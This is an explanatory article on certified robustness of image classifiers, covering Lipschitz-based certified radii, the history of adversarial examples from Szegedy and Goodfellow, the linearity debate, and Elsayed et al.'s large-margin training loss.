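# Why large-margin training and Lipschitz-based defences certify image classifiers only in small neighbourhoods

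## Images as points, margins as distances, and what a certificate proves

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, lorry or frog. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes on labelled pictures. A network can classify ordinary photographs very accurately and still fail on one that someone has altered by an amount too small to notice. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error, without any change that would matter to a person, is called an adversarial example.

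Researchers have tried two related remedies. Large-margin training tries to move the boundaries where the network's answer changes further from the training images. Lipschitz-based defences limit how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. This limit lets researchers compute a distance for a given image and prove that no alteration smaller than that distance changes the answer. The distances proved so far for natural photographs are small.

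### Pictures as points

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image has 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection, and at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 150,528 numbers. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which is why papers in this field use fractions such as 8/255.

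Such a list is a point in a space with 3,072 or 150,528 dimensions, and altering the image moves it to another point. Two common measures of the size of that move are the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value, and the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. All the points within a distance ε of an image form a ball around it, which is round in ℓ2 and a cube in ℓ∞. At the corners of the cube, every value has changed by the full ε.

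For each point the network computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. (These are the raw scores, before any conversion into probabilities.) The scores change continuously as the image moves, while the predicted class jumps. It jumps at the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes tie for first place. Two quantities follow, and papers often call both of them "the margin":

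- The score gap is the highest score minus the runner-up. It is a difference between outputs, and one run of the network gives it.
- The input margin is the distance from the image to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. It is a length in pixel space.

A defence needs a large input margin, but only the score gap is easy to compute. For a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b and predicts a class from its sign, the score gives the input margin exactly, as |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. Deep networks have no such formula. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call a classifier ε-robust at an image if its prediction is the same everywhere in the ball of radius ε around that image. They note that deciding this exactly is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and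 replaces negative ones with zero. For large networks, an exact answer takes too much computation for routine use, so people settle for bounds.

Whether an altered image is an adversarial example depends on how a person would label it, as well as on the classifier's stability. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) compare the trained classifier with a hypothetical one that labels every input as a person would. An altered image is an adversarial example if it lies within the permitted distance of the original, the hypothetical classifier gives both images the same meaningful label, and the trained classifier labels the original correctly but the altered image incorrectly. In their illustration, a network labels a slightly noisy image of a panda as a wombat. If the image were altered until it really looked like a wombat, it would not be an adversarial example.

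### From the score gap to a certified radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if the distance between any two outputs is at most L times the distance between the corresponding inputs. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. The proofs below also hold for any larger L, but they then yield a smaller ball.

With two classes, the network has a single score, positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score has Lipschitz constant L, a step of length r from an image changes it by at most L·r. So if the image's score is s and r is smaller than |s|/L, the score cannot reach zero and the prediction stays the same. Petersen and Zech prove the certificate in this form for images that the classifier gets right.

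With more classes there is a whole vector of scores, and the Lipschitz bound applies to the vector. Suppose a step of length r lowers the top score by u and raises a rival's score by v. Both are components of the change in the score vector, whose total length is at most L·r, so

u² + v² ≤ (L·r)².

The gap between the two scores shrinks by u + v. How large can that sum be? Since (u + v)² = 2(u² + v²) − (u − v)², it can never exceed √2·L·r, and it gets there only when u and v are equal. The top class therefore stays ahead of this rival as long as √2·L·r is smaller than the gap between them. Every other rival starts at least as far behind as the runner-up, so the runner-up's gap covers them all:

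certified radius = score gap / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early statement of this result, with essentially this proof. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, derived the same √2 by considering the output scores. For the prediction to change, the score vector must reach a tie, and the nearest tie is where the top two scores meet halfway. Each score moves by half the gap, so the vector moves by the gap divided by √2, whereas it would move by the full gap if only one score changed.

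The factor of √2 is specific to the ℓ2 distance. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the general version in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If inputs and outputs both use the ℓp distance and L is the Lipschitz constant for that distance, the divisor is 2^(1−1/p)·L. The factor multiplying L is √2 for ℓ2. For ℓ∞ it is 2, because the top score can fall by the full L·r while the rival rises by the same amount.

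One can also avoid the √2 by bounding score differences directly. In many networks the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the same internal features. The Lipschitz constant of the difference between two scores is then at most the features' Lipschitz constant times the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues bounded the features' Lipschitz constant, computed a radius for each rival class and kept the smallest.

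A larger score gap does not by itself mean a larger certified radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes no predictions, because the scores stay in the same order. The score gap becomes ten times as large, but so does L, because the outputs for the same two inputs are now ten times as far apart. The certified radius therefore stays the same. A training method that enlarges the score gap increases the certified radius only if L grows by a smaller factor.

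Brau and colleagues plot this around a single CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, has a score gap of 10.2 at the photograph, which falls to zero after an ℓ2 step of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, built so that L is at most 1, certifies a radius of about 0.24. By the formula, its score gap must be about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, yet its certified radius is more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails. The formula also means that any valid L for the ResNet must be at least about 103, and the bounds that can be proved for ordinary networks are far higher.

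The proof compares the original image only with points inside the ball, so L needs to hold only there, and this local constant may be much smaller than the global one. A constant computed over a ball of radius R can never certify a radius larger than R, a limit that Petersen and Zech build into their version of the theorem. Enlarging R raises this limit but can also raise the constant. Avant and Morgansen therefore propose enlarging the ball until the inequality fails.

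### Bounds from below and from above

The certified radius is a lower bound on the input margin and is usually smaller than it. The L in the formula may be larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Even the true constant measures the steepest change anywhere, and the change may be more gradual between this image and its nearest boundary. The two are equal only in special cases, such as the linear classifier or a two-class network whose score rises at exactly the maximum permitted rate with distance from the boundary.

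An attack is an algorithm that searches near an image for a point where the prediction changes. If it finds one at distance r, then r is an upper bound on the input margin. If it fails, we learn very little, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate and a successful attack together bracket the input margin, but the gap between the two bounds varies greatly. For one image and a small CIFAR-10 network, Avant and Morgansen could rule out any change of class within 0.0042, while the nearest change their attacks found was at 2.6, some 600 times further away. We can't tell from those two numbers alone whether the network is fragile or the bound is poor. Tsuzuku and colleagues got a far narrower bracket on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, with a network they had trained to have large certified radii. The median ratio of the attack's distance to the certified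 radius was 1.72.

Certificates and attacks also bound robust accuracy over a whole test set. For a given radius ε, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its prediction stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around the image. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound on this share because it counts only the correctly classified images whose certified radius is at least ε. Robust accuracy under attack is an upper bound because it counts every image on which a given set of attacks fails, even if another attack would succeed.

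*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) reports both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for one 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. The network classified 72.16% of unaltered test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 64.12% under projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss. The certificate guaranteed correct classification within the radius for 58.26% of the images. True robust accuracy therefore lies between 58.26% and 64.12%. For the 5.9% of test images in that gap, the network was right and the attack failed, but the certificate could not rule out a successful attack.

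In a smaller comparison by the same team, the upper figure depended on the attack used. On the first 100 test images, where the network's ordinary accuracy was 78.4%, one attack lowered it to 71.0% and another did not lower it at all. Anyone who ran only the second attack would have reported no weakness at this radius. The labels in this literature can also mislead. Li and colleagues label their certified figure simply "robust", a word that other papers use for accuracy under attack.

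### Stable, which is less than correct

The certificate formula uses the network's scores and L, but not the true label. If the network misclassifies a photograph with a large score gap, the certificate is just as valid, and it guarantees the same wrong label throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label when the classifier is used, which no current method has.

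In the extreme case, a network gives every image the same label, so its input margin is infinite everywhere. Tsuzuku and colleagues observe that constant functions like this become the best solution for their training method when the required radius is extremely large. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts a certified image only if the network also classifies it correctly. On CIFAR-10, whose test set is split equally among ten classes, the constant network scores 10% at every radius.

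A certified ball could be too large. If it contained pictures that a person would put in different classes, the certificate would also prove that the classifier mislabels at least one of them, since it guarantees that every picture in the ball gets the same label. The formula does not rule this out. Whether this matters in practice depends on how far apart pictures of different classes lie.

A classifier's robustness is also distinct from how much can be proved about it. A linear classifier has an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny. A network may resist every known attack and still have no usable proof of robustness. A small certified radius is therefore weak evidence that the true input margin is small, unless independent evidence shows that the bound is tight.

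The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic and a valid upper bound on L, but a deployed certifier is a program that rounds. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of one published certifier that found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program reported that a network was both correct and certified on 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although more than 98.42% of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. They also warn about the power method, a common procedure for estimating how much a layer can stretch its input. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L. Because the formula divides by L, the certified radius is then too large.

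### What a radius amounts to in grey levels

Radii such as 36/255 are hard to picture because the same ℓ2 radius allows many different changes to an image. Spread evenly over all d values of an image, a change of ℓ2 size r alters each value by 255·r/√d grey levels. For CIFAR-10, √3,072 is about 55.4, so a radius of 36/255 allows an even change of 0.65 of a grey level, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. For ImageNet, a radius of 1 is much larger, but √150,528 is about 388, so the even change is 0.66 of a grey level.

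Changing k pixel values by one whole grey level each moves the image a distance of √k/255. The CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 therefore allows 36² = 1,296 such changes, or a change of 36 levels in a single value.

| ℓ2 radius | Even change to every value | Values that can each move by one level | Largest change to one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 on MNIST (784 values) | 9.3 levels | all 784 | the full range |
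| 36/255 on CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 0.65 level | 1,296 | 36 levels |
| 1 on ImageNet (150,528 values) | 0.66 level | 65,025 | the full range |

The MNIST row is the median certified radius that Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained. An MNIST pixel is a single value between 0 and 1, so changing one pixel moves the image a distance of at most 1. They could therefore rule out every single-pixel attack for more than half of the test digits. A radius of 1 is not enough for colour images, because each pixel has three values and changing a pixel from black to white is a step of length √3, about 1.73.

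So the same ℓ2 ball contains both an invisible change spread over the whole image and a plainly visible change to one spot, and a proof has to cover both. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube. At a radius of 8/255, a common choice on CIFAR-10, it lets every value move by eight levels at once, but none by nine. The ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 allows a single value to change by 36 levels, which is well outside this cube. The cube's corners are at an ℓ2 distance of 8/255 × 55.4, or about 1.74, from the image, far outside the ℓ2 ball. Neither region contains the other, and a certificate for one proves little about the other. To cover the whole cube, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius about twelve times as large as 36/255.

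## The discovery of adversarial examples and the first Lipschitz explanation

People attacked other classifiers before they attacked deep networks. Spammers disguised telltale words and added innocent ones to their messages. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the first systematic attacks on linear classifiers to work on spam filters. Around 2013, some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool.

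*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) showed that these too were easy to evade. The attack follows the gradient, the direction in which a small step changes the classifier's score fastest, and stays within a fixed distance of the starting point. In one demonstration, it altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7, though the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. In another, adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF file was almost always enough to get it past a linear detector. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, because their scores were nearly flat around many of the malicious files and the attack had no useful gradient to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, the attack succeeded far more often.

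Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, where the changes needed were almost invisible. Their paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, posted in December 2013, gave adversarial examples their name. ICLR (2024), a leading machine-learning conference, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award.

### The search for the smallest change

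Take an image x and a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest change r, measured in ℓ2, for which the network labels x + r as l and every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they solved an easier problem:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with all pixel values between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network confidently assigns the label l, and the constant c sets how heavily the length of the change is penalised. If c is too high, the image barely changes and keeps its label, while if c is too low, the label changes but the alteration is larger than necessary. For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that uses gradients and a running estimate of curvature, here restricted to legal pixel values. They then adjusted c by a line search, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes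 as a one-dimensional search, for instance by bisection, for the c that gives the shortest successful change.

The method would find the shortest change that causes the misclassification if the loss were convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the method can return a longer change than necessary. The length of each successful change is therefore an upper bound on the input margin.

The team attacked several small networks for MNIST digits and two large networks, AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet classified ImageNet pictures and was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in a picture. QuocNet had about a billion parameters and had learned from ten million unlabelled YouTube images. The team added a classifier on top of it to decide whether a picture showed a car. For every image they tried, on every network, they found an adversarial example that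 was hard to tell from the original by eye. In their illustration for AlexNet, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, or about 1.7 grey levels. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of pixel values gives an ℓ2 distance of about 2.5.

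### Distances on MNIST

The team measured the average distortion needed to reduce six MNIST classifiers' accuracy on the training images to zero. Three of the classifiers were linear and differed only in the strength, λ, of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

| Classifier | Test error | Average distortion | As an ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
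| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder features with a linear classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay needed the largest distortion, more than twice that of the one with the weakest, but it misclassified a fifth of the test digits. Among the linear models, a wider margin therefore came with lower accuracy. This trade-off does not hold across the whole table. The autoencoder model needed more distortion than the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay and made about a quarter as many test errors.

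Random changes did far less damage than adversarial ones. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, one sixteenth of the size, reduced accuracy to 0%. The search continued until it succeeded, so 0% was guaranteed, but it was surprising how small the changes were. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 was larger than the adversarial distortion for four of the six models, and it caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers. This noise has a total ℓ2 length of about 2.8 spread over 784 directions, so it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one direction fixed in advance.

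### One network's errors fool another

Szegedy and colleagues found that many adversarial examples made for one network also caused errors in others, an effect now called transfer. These examples were therefore not quirks of a single training run.

Their first comparison tested the examples made for each of the six classifiers on the other five. Some of the error rates overstate the effect of the alterations. Examples made for the first linear classifier produced 22.7% errors on the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay, but that model already got 21.2% of the unaltered training images wrong. The networks with hidden layers had no training errors, so any errors they made here were due to the alterations. Examples made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, while those made for the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network 6.6% of the time. The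 highest rates came from examples made for the linear classifier with the strongest weight decay, which fooled the same two networks 47% and 48.1% of the time. These examples were also the most distorted, but the size of the distortion alone does not explain the errors, because Gaussian noise more than twice as large caused error rates of only 4.3% and 5%.

In a second experiment, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves, trained two networks on one half and one on the other, and attacked the test digits. They then repeated the comparison with the distortions enlarged to 0.1.

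| Change to the test digits | Errors by a network trained on the same half | Errors by a network trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful change (about 0.06) | 6.25% and 26.2% | 5.1% to 8.2% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 96% and 98% | 22% to 50% |
| Gaussian noise of 0.1 | 2.6% to 2.8% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

These networks misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits, so for the smallest changes that fooled the first network, transfer between networks trained on the two halves was real but modest. Transfer became large only when the changes went well past the first network's decision boundary.

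*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the adversarial examples that fool both of two fully connected MNIST networks span a 25-dimensional space. It also reports that, in adversarial directions, the decision boundaries of different models lie at similar distances from the data. Retraining by the same method is therefore unlikely to give much wider margins.

Recent papers differ on how well adversarial changes transfer between ordinary networks, and similarity of design probably explains much of the difference. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), pixel changes transferred between ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random seed. Larger changes strengthened the attack on the first network but, unlike in the MNIST experiment, did not improve transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found only weak transfer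 between ordinary classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between closely related ordinary networks and much less between unrelated ones. The last two papers also found that adversarial training, which means training on images that an attack has already perturbed, can make networks share weaknesses, because changes transferred better among networks trained this way.

### Multiplying the layers

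Two nearly identical images can get very different scores only if the network stretches the distance between them. Szegedy and colleagues therefore calculated how much each layer can stretch distances.

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU. Adding the constant does not change the distance between two outputs, and ReLU never increases it. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most the operator norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector and equals its largest singular value. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, does not increase distances either. For a convolutional layer, W is enormous, but because the same filters apply at every position, a Fourier transform breaks it into one small matrix per frequency. The operator norm of W is the largest operator norm among these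 matrices.

The bounds then multiply. If the first layer stretches a distance by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch it by at most L₁·L₂, and so on up to the last layer:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues tabulated bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. None of them looks alarming alone. Their product is

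2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000.

This leaves out AlexNet's contrast-normalisation layers, whose factor depends on a constant that the table does not give.

The paper did not turn these bounds into a certified radius, but the formula of score gap divided by √2·L does so at once. Suppose AlexNet's top score leads the runner-up by 10. The certified radius is then

10 / (√2 × 793,000) ≈ 0.000009.

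A change of one grey level in a single pixel value is some 440 times longer. The certified ball therefore contains no other picture that an ordinary image file could store. To certify a radius of 36/255, the score gap would have to be about 158,000. (The calculation assumes pixel values between 0 and 1, a scale that the table does not state. If the bounds refer to values from 0 to 255, the radius on the usual scale is 255 times smaller still.)

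The attack on AlexNet succeeded at an average distance of about 2.5, so the true margin could lie almost anywhere between nearly zero and that distance. Much of this gap arises because the product is exact only when each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. For the convolutional layers of another trained AlexNet, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a product of about 2,510, while local estimates around 500 photographs are at most 1.44. The product is still quick to compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as arguably still the most popular bound for large networks.

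Szegedy and colleagues cautioned that large bounds do not automatically mean that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds guarantee that there are none. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training, which they hoped would improve the network's accuracy on new images, but they did not test the idea.

The Lipschitz bounds must be small relative to the score gap, because shrinking all the scores lowers the bounds without enlarging the certified radius. Penalising the bounds therefore helps only if training also keeps the scores apart.

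In slides for a Carnegie Mellon University reading group's discussion of the paper in November 2014, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the speaker called the Lipschitz account unpersuasive because the constant describes the whole function rather than its behaviour near a given image. This is a fair objection to the account as a diagnosis, since one steep region far from a photograph is enough to make L large, but it does not undermine the certificate. Brau and colleagues call the Lipschitz account a preliminary explanation, and it does not explain transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged.

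### Rare but everywhere

A network can do well on new images and still make errors on images very close to nearly all of them. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of such low probability that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie as densely among ordinary images as the rational numbers do among the reals.

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the analogy concrete with a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier passes any random test, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. They also pointed out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange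 classifier.

The conjecture that errors are dense cannot be literally true of these networks. AlexNet has a finite Lipschitz constant, so any image with a positive score gap has a ball around it, however small, in which the label never changes and errors therefore cannot be dense. A looser version, in which errors sit in many small, scattered pockets, could still be true. This matters in practice because, according to *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), isolated examples or very thin pockets would be much less worrying than large regions. The 25-dimensional space that two MNIST networks share is evidence for large regions, at least on digits.

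### Too linear, or not linear enough

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause was far more ordinary: the networks behave too much like linear functions. Consider a weighted sum w·x and a change η that moves each of the n pixel values by at most ε. The new sum is w·x + w·η. To increase it as much as possible, move every value by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. If the weights have average size m, the sum grows by

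w·η = ε·m·n.

The limit ε on each value stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the sum grows with n. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 values, and moving each by one grey level, a change too small to see, can shift the sum, and therefore the score, by about 590 times the average weight.

Deep networks are not linear, but designers choose units such as ReLU partly because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. If a network is roughly linear around an image, one gradient should be enough to find a change that fools it. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its sign. With changes of about one grey level, it changed GoogLeNet's classification of an image from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, it gave a linear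 classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deep network 89.4%. But moving every pixel by a quarter of the full range gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 7, well above the 1.6 to 3.9 that Szegedy and colleagues had needed.

The method also generated adversarial examples quickly enough to use them in training. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed them into the training of a larger network, whose error rate under the same attack was 17.9%. That figure comes from a single one-step attack, so a better attack might have caused more errors.

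Linearity may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A change need only point roughly along the gradient, so adversarial examples should fill broad regions, and networks that learn the same task should end up with similar gradients. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports a test of this. When a deep network and a linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A network of radial basis units, which respond only near particular points and are far from linear, agreed with the deep network 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared errors.

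Tanay and Griffin's main objection is that the argument considers the growth of w·η but not of w·x. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so their ratio stays constant. To check this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of dimensions by 51, and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing errors on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The altered digits looked equally distorted at both sizes.

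Tanay and Griffin also built a case with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and a right half that is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the noise and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight. To move an image to the classifier's boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then also call the image halfway between the classes. So a linear classifier with 10,000 input dimensions does not necessarily have adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin proposed instead that boundaries can lie very close to the images in directions where images hardly vary.

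How fast w·x grows depends on how the weights relate to the picture. In the enlarged digits the weights match the picture, and the contributions of neighbouring pixels add up. If the weights are random, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so w·x grows only like √n while w·η still grows like n, and the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues holds. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a version of this for convolutional networks with random weights and smooth activation functions. With probability at least 0.95, one gradient step flips the output, and for typical inputs the step's length is of the order of |x|/√d, where d is the number of input values. This is the root-mean-square pixel value, so it does not grow with the size of the image. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes over such a distance,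 which is the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed. It covers untrained networks, whose weights have nothing to do with the pictures.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear account directly on trained networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network divides pixel space into a great many pieces and is exactly linear within each one. They computed every piece that the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient adversarial example passes through. If the linear account held exactly, both ends would lie in one piece. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. The linear functions on these pieces were not close to parallel, since the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average.

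This refutes the strict assumption, but the attack still works as long as the first gradient points roughly towards an error. Another of their measurements is harder to reconcile with the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same lines than ordinary networks, so the more robust networks were also more linear.

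## Widening the margin with a linear estimate: Elsayed et al.

A linear classifier's margin has an exact formula, so if a network is almost linear around an image, its input margin there should be easy to estimate. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a training method based on this idea, which estimates the margin at every training image and adds a penalty wherever the estimate is too small.

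Elsayed et al. modelled their method on the support vector machine, a linear classifier from the 1990s that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which |w·x + b| = 1 for the nearest training image. An image's distance from the boundary is |w·x + b| divided by ‖w‖, the length of w, so the nearest image is 1/‖w‖ away. The widest margin therefore comes from the smallest ‖w‖ that keeps every training image on its correct side with |w·x + b| at least 1. This is a convex problem, so standard algorithms reliably find the best solution.

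For a deep network, the margin between the correct class y and a rival class i is the length of the shortest change δ that makes their scores equal:

f_y(x + δ) = f_i(x + δ).

The scores are nonlinear functions of the image, so this equation can have many solutions, and finding one does not rule out a closer one. Computing the exact distance is too slow even for a single image on a large network. Training would require computing it for every image at every pass, as well as how it changes with the weights.

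### The linearised margin

Let g = f_y − f_i be the lead of the correct class over its rival. Elsayed and colleagues replaced g by its tangent at the image:

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

The two classes tie when ∇g(x)·δ = −g(x). By Hölder's inequality, a change of length ‖δ‖ in the ℓp distance can alter this sum by at most ‖∇g(x)‖_q · ‖δ‖, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some direction always achieves the maximum. The shortest change that produces a tie therefore has length

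linearised margin = |f_y(x) − f_i(x)| / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖_q.

The denominator uses the dual norm. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of absolute values. The formula is exact for linear classifiers, and the support vector machine's margin of 1/‖w‖ is a special case.

Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the score gap but not the linearised margin, because the gradients grow by the same factor. The linearised margin closely resembles a certified radius, which divides the same lead by a Lipschitz constant. But the Lipschitz constant bounds the slope everywhere in the ball, while the linearised margin uses only the slope at the image. The linearised margin is therefore never smaller than the radius that the Lipschitz constant of g certifies, and it may be much larger.

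### The loss, and a shortcut in training it

The training loss for an image and a rival class is a hinge:

max(0, γ − (f_y(x) − f_i(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_i(x)‖_q).

The loss for a rival class is zero once the linearised margin reaches the threshold γ. If the image is misclassified as that class, the margin is negative, so the loss exceeds γ. Elsayed and colleagues either added the losses for all rival classes or kept only the largest.

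Elsayed and colleagues could apply the loss at any set of layers, including the input. At a hidden layer, the same formula uses the gradient with respect to that layer's activations instead of the pixels, and estimates how far the activations would have to move to produce a tie. At the last hidden layer the estimate is exact, because the scores are weighted sums of the activations there. But a wide margin at a hidden layer guarantees little at the input. If the map from the input to that layer has Lipschitz constant K, a true hidden margin of m guarantees an input margin of only m/K, and the hidden-layer loss does not keep K small.

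Training on this loss exactly takes a lot of computation because the denominator contains a gradient, which the weight update has to differentiate again. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) asked whether these second derivatives exist. For ReLU networks they exist almost everywhere, because within one linear piece the gradient with respect to the pixels is a product of weight matrices, which varies smoothly with the weights. Elsayed and colleagues avoided the second differentiation by recomputing the denominator at each pass and treating it as a constant in the update.

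For a linear classifier with b = 0, the margin is w·x/‖w‖, and its true gradient with respect to w is the part of x perpendicular to w, divided by ‖w‖. The shortcut treats the denominator as constant, so its gradient is all of x divided by ‖w‖. The extra part, parallel to w, only lengthens w, which raises the score and the slope together and leaves the margin unchanged. In a deep network, too, an update that ignores the slope can make the scores steeper as it widens the lead.

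Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, measured the effect of such a shortcut in their own margin method, which repeats the linear step until the class changes. Their ordinary MNIST network misclassified 1.79% of unaltered test digits. Training with constant gradients reduced this to 1.46%. Training with full gradients reduced it to 0.90%, but each pass through the training data took 6 to 14 times as long as in ordinary training. Their re-implementation of Elsayed and colleagues' main ideas had an error rate slightly above 1.46%. These are a competitor's results, and they measure ordinary errors rather than robustness.

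### What the experiments found

Elsayed and colleagues compared their loss with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, on three image datasets. They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method and with an iterated version that takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient before each one. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the network under attack, whereas a black-box attacker has to compute the changes on another network and rely on them to fool the target as well.

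| Images | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Black-box, ε = 0.1 | 90% accuracy, against 67% with cross-entropy |
| CIFAR-10 | ε = 0.1 | About 14 points more than with cross-entropy |
| ImageNet | White-box, fast gradient sign | 44% accuracy, against 33% with cross-entropy |

Computing a gradient for every rival class would have been too slow on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so the loss used only one rival class per image. One NeurIPS reviewer doubted that this was a reasonable substitute.

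The margin loss also helped when many training labels were wrong and when there were few training images. Yan and colleagues found a similar benefit on MNIST. When 55,000 of the 60,000 training digits had random labels, ordinary training gave an error rate above 40%, while their own margin method stayed below 10%. Their version of Elsayed and colleagues' loss also did well, though always less well than their own method. The linearised margin can be an inaccurate distance and still be useful for this purpose, as long as training with it leads to a classifier that generalises better.

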